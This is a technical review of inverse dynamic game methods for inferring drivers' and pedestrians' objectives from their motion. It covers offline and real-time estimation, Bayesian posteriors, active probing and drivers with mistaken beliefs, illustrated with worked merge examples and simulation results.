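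Drivers can also look less concerned than they are if the observer's model ends the game too early. In the open-loop merge with two halves, she speeds up by 0.57 m/s in the first half and he slows down by 1.14, which leaves a shortfall of 2.29. If the observer thinks the merge ends there, both drivers seem content with a large shortfall, and the observer infers weights of 0.25 and 0.5. If the observer includes the second half in the equations, even without having seen it, the inferred weights are the correct 1 and 2. The direction of the error depends on whether the driver's present action looks too large or too small for its immediate effect.

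In both cases, the observer needs to know roughly how long the encounter will last. Peters and colleagues also gave the estimators the cars' destinations, which an observer on a real road usually doesn't know. Their method can run repeatedly on a moving window of recent data, so it is suitable for use during an encounter.

### Drivers who react during the encounter

The KKT conditions are much harder to use in a feedback game. Driver 1's current action depends on how driver 2's rule will respond at the next step, which depends on how driver 1's rule will respond after that, and so on. The conditions for one step therefore contain the solutions of all later steps. Li and colleagues expected numerical difficulties in extending the residual method to such games, so they returned to guessing the weights and solving the forward game, but found an efficient way to improve each guess.

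The algorithm starts with a guess of the weights and the initial state. It approximates the game near the current trajectory with one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, solves that game exactly, updates the trajectory, and repeats until the trajectory barely changes. It then calculates which small change in the initial state would improve the match with the recording, and adjusts the initial state in that direction. After solving the game again, it adjusts the weights in the same way.

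The exact direction of improvement is hard to calculate, because changing the weights changes the trajectory, which changes the simplified game. Li and colleagues approximate the direction by holding the simplified dynamics and features fixed. In their tests, the resulting step almost always improved the match.

The two-half merge shows how the correction works. Fitting an open-loop model to the feedback motion gave weights of 0.75 and 1.75. In a feedback game with these weights, driver 1 speeds up by 0.29 m/s and then 0.57 m/s, but in the recording she speeds up by 0.33 m/s and then 0.67 m/s. Because she sped up more than predicted, her weight on the gap needs to rise. With weights of 1 and 2, the feedback game reproduces both drivers' motion exactly.

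The test used the simulated motorway scene, a 40-step encounter in which one driver guides another into a lane. In the harder version, the estimator received neither car's speed and no data at all for steps 11 to 19, as if something had blocked the view. Across ten noise levels, the feedback method recovered motion closer to the truth than the 2021 open-loop method did. Its weights also gave better predictions when the cars started from new positions, which is a harder test than reproducing the recorded encounter.

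A three-car version added another vehicle that the follower had to avoid while staying close to the leader. This made the follower's objective non-convex and caused numerical problems for the open-loop method, so Li and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights. The feedback method again did better than the open-loop method.

The simulated drivers were playing a feedback game, so the comparison shows how much accuracy an observer can lose by assuming the wrong kind of equilibrium.

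### Maximum-entropy games

The maximum-entropy model offers another way to handle motion that isn't perfectly optimal. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to several players. The natural first idea is a single probability distribution over everyone's joint motion. Its exponent, however, contains the sum of all the players' costs, so a motion is probable when the *total* cost is low. That describes a team. For Nash players, they use a separate distribution for each one:

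Pᵢ(ξ) ∝ exp(−Cᵢ(ξ))

Here ξ is the joint trajectory of all players and Cᵢ is player i's own cost. To avoid summing over all possible trajectories, they use Levine and Koltun's quadratic approximation around the recorded trajectory. As with the residual method, this gives one estimation problem per player.

The feedback version needs an extra first step, in which the researcher estimates the other players' rules and builds them into the dynamics. In the two-half merge, driver 1 would face a car that slows by a quarter of the shortfall in the first half and by half of what remains in the second. Inferring her objective is then a single-driver problem again, but with surroundings that react to her. Inga and colleagues acknowledge that requiring these rules may be restrictive. The rules are easy to estimate when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, but often not otherwise.

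The test used a ball rolling on a beam instead of traffic, and two simulated players tilted the beam together. The table shows the weights recovered for player 1. The open-loop and cooperative columns come from a non-linear version of the game, and the feedback column from a linear one.

| Player 1's feature (squared) | True weight | Open-loop Nash | Feedback Nash | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
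| Ball position | 20 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| Ball speed | 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Beam angle | 1 | 2.35 | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Beam rotation speed | 1 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| Own torque | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Nash methods get the dominant weight almost right, but not the weight on beam angle. The feedback method's estimate of the angle weight is negative, which would mean that player 1 prefers a tilted beam. The estimated weights still reproduce the players' motion closely, and the largest error in the state is about 1% of its maximum, so the motion evidently contained little information about how much player 1 minded the angle.

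In the cooperative game, the method gave both players nearly the same weights on the four features they share, though player 1's true weight on the ball's position was twenty times player 2's. A team's motion depends only on the sum of its members' costs, and the maximum-entropy principle does not favour either player when dividing that sum. Inga and colleagues describe the recovered sum as resembling the true one, which is fair for most of the features, but the combined weight on beam angle was 1.2 instead of 11.

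Noise hurt the feedback method most. Its largest error in the state rose from 1.3% of the maximum without noise to 30% when the noise had about a tenth of the signal's amplitude. The cooperative method's error stayed below 2% throughout, probably because it needs only one fit, whereas the feedback method needs one fit per player and an estimate of the players' rules.

In simulation, researchers can also break an assumption on purpose. Inga Charaja's dissertation, *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, tested how well such methods work when the features in the model differ from those the players use. It also applied the methods to people who shared a steering task, where nobody knew the true features.

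### Players whose movements are noisy

So far the noise has mostly been in the sensors, but people also move imprecisely, and a gust of wind or an uneven road can push a car off course. Günther and colleagues model these effects as random disturbances to the state, and they assume linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Each player minimises her *expected* cost, and in such a game her best feedback rule is the same as it would be without noise. The observer can therefore estimate the objectives and the amount of noise separately.

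The method first uses many recordings of the same game to estimate each player's feedback rule at each moment. It then inserts these rules into the equations that link rules to costs in linear-quadratic games, which makes each player's equations linear in that player's weights. Finally, it estimates the size of the disturbances from the part of the motion that the dynamics and inputs don't explain.

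In this method, the disturbances help an observer infer the drivers' objectives. If two drivers always followed exactly the same paths, the observer couldn't tell whether one of them slowed down because the gap was small or because his speed was high. Disturbances push the drivers into slightly different states each time, and the observer can learn from their corrections what they respond to.

Günther and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated game with two players, two state variables and 20 recordings. With 20 time steps from each recording, the average motion computed from the estimated weights was off by 0.2% for the state and 6% for the inputs, and the variances were off by 11 to 14%. Using all 500 steps reduced the errors to below 0.01% for the average motion and 1 to 2% for the variances, but raised the computing time from 1.4 to 16.8 seconds.

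Other recent work relaxes some assumptions. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) allows objectives to change during the game, which might suit a driver who gets more anxious as her lane runs out. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) allows the noise to depend on the state and on the players' inputs, so a model can make hard braking less precise than gentle braking. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) adds constraints. It argues that the equilibrium-constrained approach doesn't characterise the cost parameters exactly because that approach relies on approximate gradients.

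Applying the method of Günther and colleagues to traffic would take considerable changes. Two strangers merge only once, so there aren't twenty merges with the same objectives to learn from. Also, the weights are unique apart from their scale only if each player's inputs can directly and independently change every state variable. Their test game meets this condition, with two inputs per player and two state variables. A scene with two cars has eight state variables, too many for each driver to control this way with only a steering wheel and pedals.

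## Inferring objectives while the encounter is under way

A vehicle in traffic can't wait for the recording to end. Suppose an automated vehicle is behind the truck and could pull out in front of the faster car. It has perhaps five seconds to estimate what that car's driver wants, and the evidence arrives during those same seconds. The vehicle therefore has to repeat a loop several times a second:

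1. Measure where the other cars are and how they are moving.
2. Compare this with what the current estimate of each driver's objective predicted, and correct the estimate.
3. Solve the forward game with the new estimate, which yields both a prediction for the others and a plan for the vehicle.
4. Carry out the first step of the plan and start again.

Inferring objectives during an encounter adds an estimation step to receding-horizon planning. The calculation must be fast because a car doing 108 km/h covers three metres in a tenth of a second, and a slow calculation produces a plan for a situation that has already changed. The estimator also has much less data than an offline method, so researchers estimate only two or three numbers per driver.

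### Updating a few numbers with a Kalman filter

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, estimate each driver's desired speed, desired lane and weight on closeness to other cars. They call this weight aggressiveness, although a high weight means a less aggressive driver. For each of the three quantities, the vehicle stores a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty, which together define a bell curve. An *unscented Kalman filter* updates the curve by trying several values around the best guess and solving the game for each. It then shifts the guess towards the values that best predicted the next measurement.

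To illustrate the update, suppose a driver on an empty road is doing 25 m/s and accelerates by 0.2 m/s² for each m/s she is below her desired speed. The vehicle estimates that desired speed at 30 m/s, give or take 4. Using trial values of 26, 30 and 34 m/s, it predicts that she will be doing about 25.2, 26.0 and 26.8 m/s one second later. It then measures her speed as 25.4 m/s, with a typical error of 0.4. That measurement alone would imply a desired speed of 27 m/s. The filter combines it with the earlier estimate to get 27.6 m/s, give or take 1.8.

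In traffic, each trial value requires solving a whole game. The filter needs 2q + 1 trial values for q unknowns, so with three unknowns per driver it must solve 7 games for one other car, 13 for two and 19 for three. Le Cleac'h and colleagues solved these games in parallel on a 16-core processor. In a simulated motorway merge, the whole loop ran an average of 132 times a second with two cars, 38 times with three and 11 times with four. The time per pass varied a lot. With three cars, it had a mean of 26 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 38 milliseconds.

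They tested the method on simulated overtaking, merging and avoiding an obstacle. Across 50 simulations, the typical error in desired speed fell by a factor of 100 within 12 seconds, and the error in desired lane by a factor of 20. The error in aggressiveness only halved. Predictions of the next three seconds were initially off by about 4 metres, but after roughly one second they were nearly as good as those of a planner that knew the true objectives. The prediction error did not fall for a planner that solved the same game but never updated its initial guess.

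The game-based predictions were more accurate than a simpler baseline that assumed every car would continue straight ahead at constant speed. The improvement was slight in overtaking and large in merging. Around the obstacle, the game-based predictions had about half the baseline's error once the estimates had settled. Most motorway driving is straight ahead at constant speed, so inferring objectives helps mainly in the few seconds when a driver has to give way.

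As in the earlier recovery tests, the simulated drivers played the game that the method assumes. The planner also assumes that they know everyone else's objectives, so it doesn't have to model their estimates of those objectives. In the experiments, the method still worked when the drivers had slightly wrong information about one another.

### Planning with the remaining uncertainty

Each trial value also gives a predicted path for the other car, and the more these paths spread out, the less certain that car's motion is. Le Cleac'h and colleagues fit ellipses around the predicted positions and require the vehicle to stay out of them. This adds almost no computing time because the filter has already calculated the paths.

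They illustrate this with a human-driven car that has to leave its lane because of an obstacle, either ahead of the automated vehicle or behind it. At first the ellipses cover both possibilities, so the automated vehicle slows down. Once the other driver's movements show which she intends, the ellipses shrink and the automated vehicle speeds up again. Without the ellipses, it doesn't slow down. This behaviour is sensible, but the example includes no collision rates, so it doesn't show how much safer the ellipses make the vehicle.

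They also found that aggressiveness is impossible to estimate when the cars are far apart, because the weight on closeness then has no effect on anyone's driving. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because the weight doesn't affect the predictions at that distance either, and it can be estimated once the cars come close. I think this is too optimistic. The vehicle behind the truck has to decide whether to pull out while the faster car is still some way back, and that decision depends heavily on how the other driver will react to closeness once the vehicle is in her lane. By the time her reaction reveals the weight, the vehicle may no longer be able to reverse its decision.

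### Differentiating through the game

*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) uses derivatives instead of trial values. The method solves the game once for the current estimate of the other players' objectives, then calculates how the solution would change if the estimate changed slightly. This shows which way to correct the estimate.

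In the one-step merge from earlier, the shortfall was s = 4/(1 + θ₁ + θ₂), which is 1 m/s at weights of 1 and 2. Differentiating the equilibrium equations shows that, at these weights, s falls at a rate of 0.25 m/s per unit of θ₁. Raising θ₁ by 0.1 would make driver 1 speed up by about 0.075 m/s more and driver 2 slow down by about 0.05 m/s less. If the recording shows driver 1 speeding up more than predicted, the estimate of θ₁ should rise. In a realistic game, the same differentiation requires solving one set of linear equations, which takes little computation compared with solving the game again.

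The method also handles hard limits, such as road edges, maximum acceleration and a minimum distance between cars. The 2021 equilibrium-constrained method could represent these only as costs. In the equations for a limit, either the limit has no effect on the driver or she is exactly at it. Suppose driver 1's car can gain at most 0.8 m/s in the time available. With the same weights, she speeds up by 0.8 m/s, he slows by 2.13 m/s, and the shortfall is 1.07. An observer who ignores the limit infers θ₁ = 0.8/1.07 = 0.75 and underestimates how much she cares. An observer who includes it finds that every weight from 0.75 upwards explains her driving equally well. The derivative is then zero, so the estimate does not change.

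Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ramp merge with three, five and seven cars, 100 times each. The automated vehicle estimated each driver's desired speed and lane from the last second of positions and headings, starting each time from its previous estimate and making at most 30 corrections. They compared it with three other planners. One estimated objectives with the 2021 method, which leaves the hard limits out of the inference. Another assumed that each driver wanted to keep her initial lane and speed, and the last assumed constant velocity and ignored interaction. The results for seven cars were:

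| Planner | Collisions | Error in objectives | Error in predicted path (m) | Time per update (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0.46 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| 2021 method | 7 | 1.93 | 2.01 | 0.63 |
| Game with fixed guess | 8 | 2.44 | 8.18 | 0.03 |
| Constant velocity | 43 | – | 3.07 | 0.03 |

The 2021 method's inferred objectives had about four times as much error, but its predicted paths were nearly as accurate. Liu and colleagues describe the safety improvement over it as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test on one collision against seven gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065, so the evidence for that improvement is suggestive at best.

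In the bottom two rows, the constant-velocity planner predicted paths much better than the game with a fixed guess, but collided five times as often. It also failed to find an acceptable plan 848 times, compared with 8 for the fixed guess. A planner that assumes nobody will make room often finds no way into dense traffic, even when other drivers would let it in. Representing other drivers' reactions therefore seems to have mattered more here than average prediction accuracy, although these simulated drivers, too, were playing the assumed game.

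The method was fast enough for real-time use only with up to three cars, where an update took 0.08 seconds. With seven cars, using a neural network to supply a first guess cut the computing time by more than 60% with little loss in performance. An update still took roughly a quarter of a second, longer than the planner's 0.1-second time step. Liu and colleagues also ran the method on a small wheeled robot, which followed another robot and then a person at up to 0.8 m/s. The calculation took 0.035 seconds on average, but following one person at walking pace is much easier than merging.

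### Why a single best answer is risky

The method of Liu and colleagues returns a single answer, the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, under which the observed motion is most probable.

Suppose the driver of the faster car is either accommodating or pushy, and both types are equally common. When the automated vehicle signals, accommodating drivers slow down with probability 0.8 and pushy ones with probability 0.3. This driver slows down. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is accommodating is now

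(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

A maximum-likelihood method compares 0.8 with 0.3 and returns "accommodating". Suppose pulling out has a value of 1 if the driver is accommodating and −10 if the driver is pushy, because a pushy driver will close the gap. A planner that uses only the maximum-likelihood answer gives pulling out a value of 1, so it pulls out. But the probability that the driver is accommodating is only 0.73, so the expected value is 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 10, or about −2, and the vehicle should stay behind the truck. Pulling out is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 91%. If the driver slowed three times, and each was independent evidence, the probability would reach 95%.

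Now suppose the cars are too far apart to interact, and a driver of either type slows down with probability 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the other car. The probability of each type rightly stays at 50% after we see her slow down. The two likelihoods are equal, but a maximum-likelihood method still returns an estimate, which may depend on where its search started.

The method also does not account for how common each type of driver is. If nine drivers in ten were pushy, the same slowing in response to the signal would make it only 23% likely that this driver was accommodating, but the maximum-likelihood answer would still be "accommodating".

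### Sampling from the possible objectives

A Bayesian method starts with a distribution over objectives, called the *prior*, and updates it after observing the motion to get the *posterior*. LUCIDGames is Bayesian, but its distribution is a bell curve, which has only one peak. If an oncoming driver will either turn left or go straight on, the centre of that curve may lie between the two, where she is least likely to go.

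*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks, to represent distributions with several peaks. The encoder turns the recent motion into a bell curve over a set of abstract numbers, and the decoder turns any sample from that curve into an objective. Because the decoder can reshape the bell curve, the resulting distribution over objectives can have two or more peaks.

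During training, a game solver computes the motion that each sampled objective would produce, and the training procedure compares it with the motion in the data. It adjusts both networks to increase

E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z))

where y is the observation, z the abstract numbers, q the encoder's bell curve and p(z) a standard one. The first term is high when the sampled objectives reproduce the observed motion. The second penalises the encoder for moving far from the standard curve, so it should do so only when the motion contains real information. To make these adjustments, the procedure needs the derivatives through the game that Liu and colleagues had worked out. Nobody has to label the training data with drivers' true objectives, and samples from the standard curve, passed through the decoder, give the prior.

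Training beforehand takes around 14 hours. Inference then doesn't need the solver, so drawing 1,000 objectives takes about 7 milliseconds. The vehicle still has to solve a game to plan its own motion.

Jain and colleagues tested this at a simulated intersection, where the other driver was equally likely to turn left across the automated vehicle's path or go straight on. They ran 1,500 trials in total, and the table gives collision rates for those in which the other driver turned left. A trial counts as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the other driver's goal, even if they did not touch.

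| What the planner used | Other car reached the intersection first | Automated vehicle reached it first |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable objective in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting point | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting point from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Random draw from the prior, no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

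Maximum-likelihood inference was hardly better than no inference. Before the other car entered the intersection, its motion fitted a wide range of goals almost equally well. In one example, the method inferred that the other car would go straight, the automated vehicle committed to a maneuver on that basis, and the method corrected its estimate too late to avoid a collision.

The second row complicates the argument against using a single objective. That planner also used one, but chose it with the help of the prior, which removed most of the danger. Planning with the whole distribution reduced the danger further, but by a smaller amount. It also made the vehicle slightly more cautious than necessary in some cases where the other driver went straight.

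The prior was accurate because the training and test encounters came from the same simulation. A vehicle trained in one city might meet a different mix of drivers in another, and its prior, now wrong, could make it confident without good reason. These results don't show how quickly the method would recover from a wrong prior.

A separate experiment placed two cars on a single-lane road and treated the rear driver's desired speed as unknown. When the front car was faster, the posterior over that speed was narrow and correct. When the front car held the rear one up, the posterior was broad, with two peaks, and close to the prior. This uncertainty is appropriate because a driver stuck behind a slower car drives much the same whether she wants to go a little faster or a lot faster.

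### Adding a camera image

A new car may enter the scene with no recorded motion, but its indicator might already be flashing. Jain and colleagues trained a version that also receives an image of the other car. In CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics, they coloured left-turning cars blue and cars going straight red, as a stand-in for indicators. When a left-turning car reached the intersection first, the collision rate was 1.57% with motion alone and 0.0% with the image as well. The automated vehicle also steered less when the other car went straight, because it no longer had to prepare for a turn.

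In a subtler test, a vehicle's colour gave no clue to its route, but a fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left because of a height limit. Seeing that a vehicle was a car raised the probability of a left turn only from 40% to 50%, yet the collision rate with left-turning cars was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without.

The images were single frames taken from above, a view that a vehicle's own cameras don't provide. The network also learns whatever associations the data contain. If trucks never turn left in the training data, nothing in the data would teach it to account for a truck whose driver ignores the height limit and turns left.

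### Acting to find out

A driver stuck behind a slower car reveals little about her desired speed, but if the slower car is the automated vehicle, it can speed up and see whether she does too. This is *active* inference, in which one player chooses its actions partly to make the other's objective easier to infer.

In Ward and colleagues' Stackelberg game, the leader has a short list of hypotheses about the follower's objective. The leader can predict how the follower would respond to each possible action under each hypothesis. It chooses the action that maximises the difference between the two most similar predictions, relative to the normal variation in the follower's behaviour. If two hypotheses predict nearly the same response, observing that response barely changes their relative probabilities.

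In one simulation, a driving assistant suggests a trajectory to a driver who, depending on their type, scales it down by 5 to 15%, follows it exactly, or scales it up by the same amount. A 15% difference between two types is 0.3 m/s if the assistant suggests 2 m/s, but 1.5 m/s if it suggests 10 m/s, which is much easier to detect through noise. The assistant identified the type faster with suggestions chosen to reveal it than with random ones, but the advantage was clear only after the first six seconds. In a second game, the leader had to find out which of three robots the follower was chasing. It sent the robots in different directions and found out far faster than with random movements. Neither simulation included collision avoidance, and the follower received the leader's planned trajectory in advance, whereas strangers on a road don't receive each other's plans.

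Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, apply the idea to the driver behind. Their automated car keeps a probability for each of 30 possible desired speeds and chooses the actions predicted to change those probabilities most. It alternates five seconds of this probing with five seconds of passive observation. In the simulation, the driver's desired speed was 25 m/s, and both cars started at 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, the most probable value was 23.56 m/s with probing and 19.86 m/s without it, because the passive estimate reflected the speed the driver was held to rather than the speed she wanted.

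The automated car then braked in front of her near a gap in the next lane until she changed lanes, because it had estimated that her desired speed was above a cutoff of 23 m/s. Wang and colleagues present this as helping a fast driver into the faster lane. She might think the car varied its speed for most of a minute for no apparent reason and then blocked her.

Researchers have also tried probing human drivers. *Information gathering actions over human internal state* (2016) proposes that an automated car nudge into a human driver's lane to test her driving style, and reports that this worked significantly better than passive estimation in simulation and in a user study. There is a reasonable case for such probing. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* argues that treating human-driven cars as moving obstacles makes an automated car defensive and hard to understand. Human drivers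 also probe when they edge towards a gap to see whether anyone will let them in.

But the driver being tested hasn't agreed to it, and she bears part of the risk. A nudge is most dangerous when she isn't paying attention, which may be what the vehicle needs to find out. A nudge may also disturb her without changing the vehicle's decision. In the earlier example, the vehicle needed 91% confidence before pulling out, and a single instance of slowing brought its confidence only to 73%, so a nudge with those response probabilities wouldn't change the decision, whatever she did.

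The probing objectives of Ward and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues contain no term for the other driver's inconvenience, though Wang and colleagues add a safety term whose weight they chose by trial. A designer could also include the courtesy term described earlier, so that the vehicle probes only when the information is worth the inconvenience to the other driver. But people could still learn how the vehicle tests them. Ward and colleagues assume that the follower never acts deceptively, but a driver who knows that automated cars give way to anyone who ignores a nudge has a good reason to ignore it, even if she would otherwise be accommodating.

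## Drivers who misjudge one another or plan only a short way ahead

The inverse games described so far assume that drivers know each other's objectives, even though the observer doesn't. A Nash equilibrium requires every driver to respond to what the others will actually do, but strangers who meet on a slip road can only guess at that.

In the one-step merge, driver 1's concern about the gap was 1 and driver 2's was 2, so she sped up by 1 m/s and he slowed by 2 m/s. If driver 1 wrongly believes that driver 2's concern is only 1, she solves the game with both concerns equal to 1, expects a shortfall of 4/3 m/s, and speeds up by 4/3 m/s. Driver 2 knows both concerns but is unaware of her mistake, so he still slows by 2 m/s. The final shortfall is 2/3 m/s, smaller than either driver expected.

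An observer who assumes shared knowledge divides each speed change by that shortfall and infers concerns of 2 and 3. Both are too high, although only driver 1 misjudged the other driver. Because these values reproduce the recording exactly, the observer cannot detect the error from it. If driver 1 had instead overestimated driver 2's concern as 4, she would have sped up by 2/3 m/s, and the same observer would have inferred 0.5 and 1.5, both too low.

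### Estimating beliefs as well as objectives

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, call the usual approach *level-1* inference. Their *level-2* inference also estimates what each driver believes about the others' objectives. (These levels are different from those of the level-k models, which count steps of reasoning.)

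In their model, driver i has her own objective θⁱⁱ and an estimate θⁱʲ of every other driver's objective. She computes a Nash equilibrium from these objectives and carries out her own part of it. The recorded motion therefore combines parts of different equilibria. In the merge, driver 1 computes (4/3, −4/3) and driver 2 computes (1, −2), so the recorded motion is (4/3, −2). The observer minimises the mismatch with the measurements, as in the equilibrium-constrained method, but estimates beliefs as well as objectives and takes each driver's motion from her own equilibrium. The algorithm solves one game per driver and differentiates through each solution, as Liu and colleagues did for a single shared game.

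Level-2 inference has many more unknowns than level-1 inference: 75 rather than 15 for five cars with three unknowns per objective. The model still allows only one kind of misjudgement. Driver 1 can be wrong about driver 2's objective, but she plans as if he knew her objective and shared her view of his own.

In the one-step merge, the observer has two speed changes from which to find four numbers. Driver 1's speed change requires only that

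her belief about his concern = 2 × her own concern − 1

The true values (a concern of 1 and a belief of 1) satisfy this, but so do the level-1 answer (a concern of 2 and a belief of 3) and everything in between.

A longer encounter can separate these explanations, because mistaken drivers see each other behave differently than they expected. Suppose the merge has two halves, and both drivers make open-loop plans at the start and again halfway, without changing their beliefs. In the first half, she speeds up by 0.80 m/s and he slows by 1.14 m/s. The gap opens faster than either expected, so they change speed less in the second half, by 0.69 and 1.03 m/s. Drivers who shared correct knowledge would have made equal changes in both halves. Level-2 inference recovers both true concerns and both beliefs from these four numbers.

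### How much error do mistaken beliefs cause?

Khan and colleagues analyse this question for linear-quadratic games, where the equilibrium conditions are linear equations, M·z = −S·x₀. Here x₀ is the starting state, z contains the motion and the costates, S is a fixed matrix, and M is a matrix that depends on the objectives. A driver with mistaken beliefs solves these equations with the wrong matrix, Mᵢ. If M is the matrix for the true objectives, the smallest error that level-1 inference can achieve is at most

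½ Σᵢ (σ_max(Mᵢ − M) / σ_min(M) · ‖zᵢ‖)²

where zᵢ is the equilibrium driver i has in mind, and σ_max and σ_min are the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound goes to zero as the beliefs approach the truth, so slight misjudgements can't spoil the fit much unless σ_min(M) is very small.

They also give a lower bound and interpret it as showing that disagreement between drivers limits how well level-1 inference can fit. The merge seems to contradict this, because it is a linear-quadratic game in which the drivers disagree, yet concerns of 2 and 3 fit with no error. The proof treats the average of the drivers' imagined equilibria as the best a level-1 model can do. In the merge, this average is (7/6, −5/3), which would leave an error. But a level-1 model has to match only each driver's own part of the equilibrium that driver imagines. Together these parts are (4/3, −2),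 which the model can match because it is an equilibrium for other objectives.

In a numerical test using a noise-free game with two players and three time steps, level-1 inference fit much worse as the players' beliefs diverged, while level-2 inference did better. Misjudgement can therefore cause a poor fit, but it can also go undetected and make the inferred weights wrong. The best level-2 fit is never worse than the best level-1 fit, because the shared knowledge that level-1 inference assumes is the special case in which everyone's beliefs agree.

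A search may not find that best fit, because the problem is non-convex even in linear-quadratic games. Khan and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which two sets of parameters have errors of 0.0612 and 0.6025, which average 0.33. If the error were convex, the set halfway between them would have an error of at most 0.33, but its error is 0.40. The two sets differ only in driver 1's own objective, so the beliefs do not cause the non-convexity here. The equilibrium-constrained method for level-1 games was already non-convex.

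### A lane change that gets stuck

Khan and colleagues also simulated two cars side by side on a road with two narrow lanes. Both drivers wanted the lane that one of them was already in, and each had a fixed belief about where the other was heading. Across 64 simulations with different beliefs, the lane change succeeded when the beliefs were correct or slightly wrong, though sometimes with aggressive manoeuvres. Larger errors often led to deadlock, in which each driver held back for the other.

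They then applied both kinds of inference to a run in which the deadlock eventually resolved. At first, both methods estimated that the two cars were heading for the middle of the road, which was also the starting guess. Level-2 inference attributed the deadlock to each driver's belief that the other wanted the middle. This was wrong, and Khan and colleagues think the non-convexity caused the error.

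Once the second car began to change lanes, level-2 inference quickly and correctly identified its driver's mistaken belief. It identified the first driver's belief only approximately, because that belief stopped affecting her driving once the cars had separated. Level-1 inference also ended with the right target lanes, so level-2 inference added an explanation of the deadlock, but only once the deadlock was ending. The delay wouldn't matter to a city regulator studying traffic patterns, which is one use Khan and colleagues suggest, but the explanation would come too late to help a stuck vehicle.

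The cars started at walking pace and, as in most of these tests, their drivers followed the assumed model.

### Drivers who correct their mistakes

These simulated drivers kept their beliefs for up to 15 seconds, whatever the other car did. Real drivers would probably revise theirs. *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulates two drivers who learn as they meet at an intersection without signals. They start with a common belief about how aggressive each of them is and update it by Bayes' rule.

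What a driver learns about another driver depends on what she thinks he knows. If he keeps going because he wrongly expects her to yield, but she assumes he knows she won't, she will take him for reckless. Chen and colleagues call a driver *empathetic* if she allows for the possibility that he has misjudged her. When both drivers were aggressive but the common belief was that neither was, or the reverse, empathetic drivers estimated each other better and achieved higher rewards.

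The effect on safety is less clear. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (2023) reports collision rates for similar encounters, in which the drivers used a neural network to evaluate their actions. With the safer of two networks, the rate was at most 0.67% when the drivers' initial beliefs were right. When those beliefs were wrong, it was 2.00% for empathetic drivers and 2.67% for non-empathetic drivers. All the rates are multiples of 1/150, so the difference between 2.00% and 2.67% may be a single collision. With the other network, empathetic drivers who wrongly thought they were both non-aggressive collided in 8% of encounters, compared with 4% for non-empathetic ones.

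Learning also makes the observer's task harder. In the two-half merge, suppose driver 1 notices how hard driver 2 brakes in the first half and corrects her belief from 1 to 2. She then speeds up by only 0.51 m/s in the second half. An observer who assumes that beliefs never change would fit her driving exactly, but would wrongly infer that her own concern is 1/3 instead of 1 and that she thought driver 2 didn't care about the gap at all.

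### Drivers who look only a short way ahead

Drivers can know each other's objectives perfectly and still differ in how much they care about what happens in a few seconds. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, represent this with a *discount factor* γ for each player:

total cost = Σₜ γᵗ · (cost at step t)

With γ = 1, every step counts equally, as in ordinary inverse games. With γ = 0.6 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a cost one second ahead counts for only 0.6% of its full value, so the player hardly plans ahead. Fitting γ makes it possible to estimate how far ahead someone looks from the data, whereas Siebinga and colleagues had to fix a horizon in advance. The solver extends the method of Liu and colleagues by adjusting each player's γ along with the goal.

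The first test used 2,500 noisy recordings of two simulated pedestrians who planned only a short way ahead and crossed a junction diagonally. When the measurements contained only positions, the recovered motion was about 30% more accurate than with γ fixed at 1. When they also included speeds, the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

Armstrong and colleagues also plotted the error for different pairs of discount factors. The error was lowest at the true values, 0.6 for both pedestrians, but it was almost as low along a narrow diagonal band where the two factors were similar and above about 0.5. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the estimates towards 1. Within the band, the choice of penalty affects the estimates more than the recording does. They acknowledge that their penalty expresses a prior belief that people are far-sighted, and that the opposite penalty would be just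 as easy to add.

The second test used drone footage of a real intersection in Aachen, where two pedestrians were crossing while one car waited to turn and another waited behind it. Estimating γ reduced the average squared-distance error by about 33%, or roughly 18% in ordinary distance. Armstrong and colleagues tested only one encounter, lasting six and a half seconds, and repeated the test with different artificial noise. They also scored the methods on the same motion used to fit them, where an extra parameter for each person was likely to reduce the error.

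A more demanding check estimated each person's goal during the encounter and compared it with that person's last recorded position. Estimating γ gave more accurate goal estimates at most steps. But when the waiting car moved off, the error fell sharply with γ fixed at 1 and rose slightly when γ was estimated.

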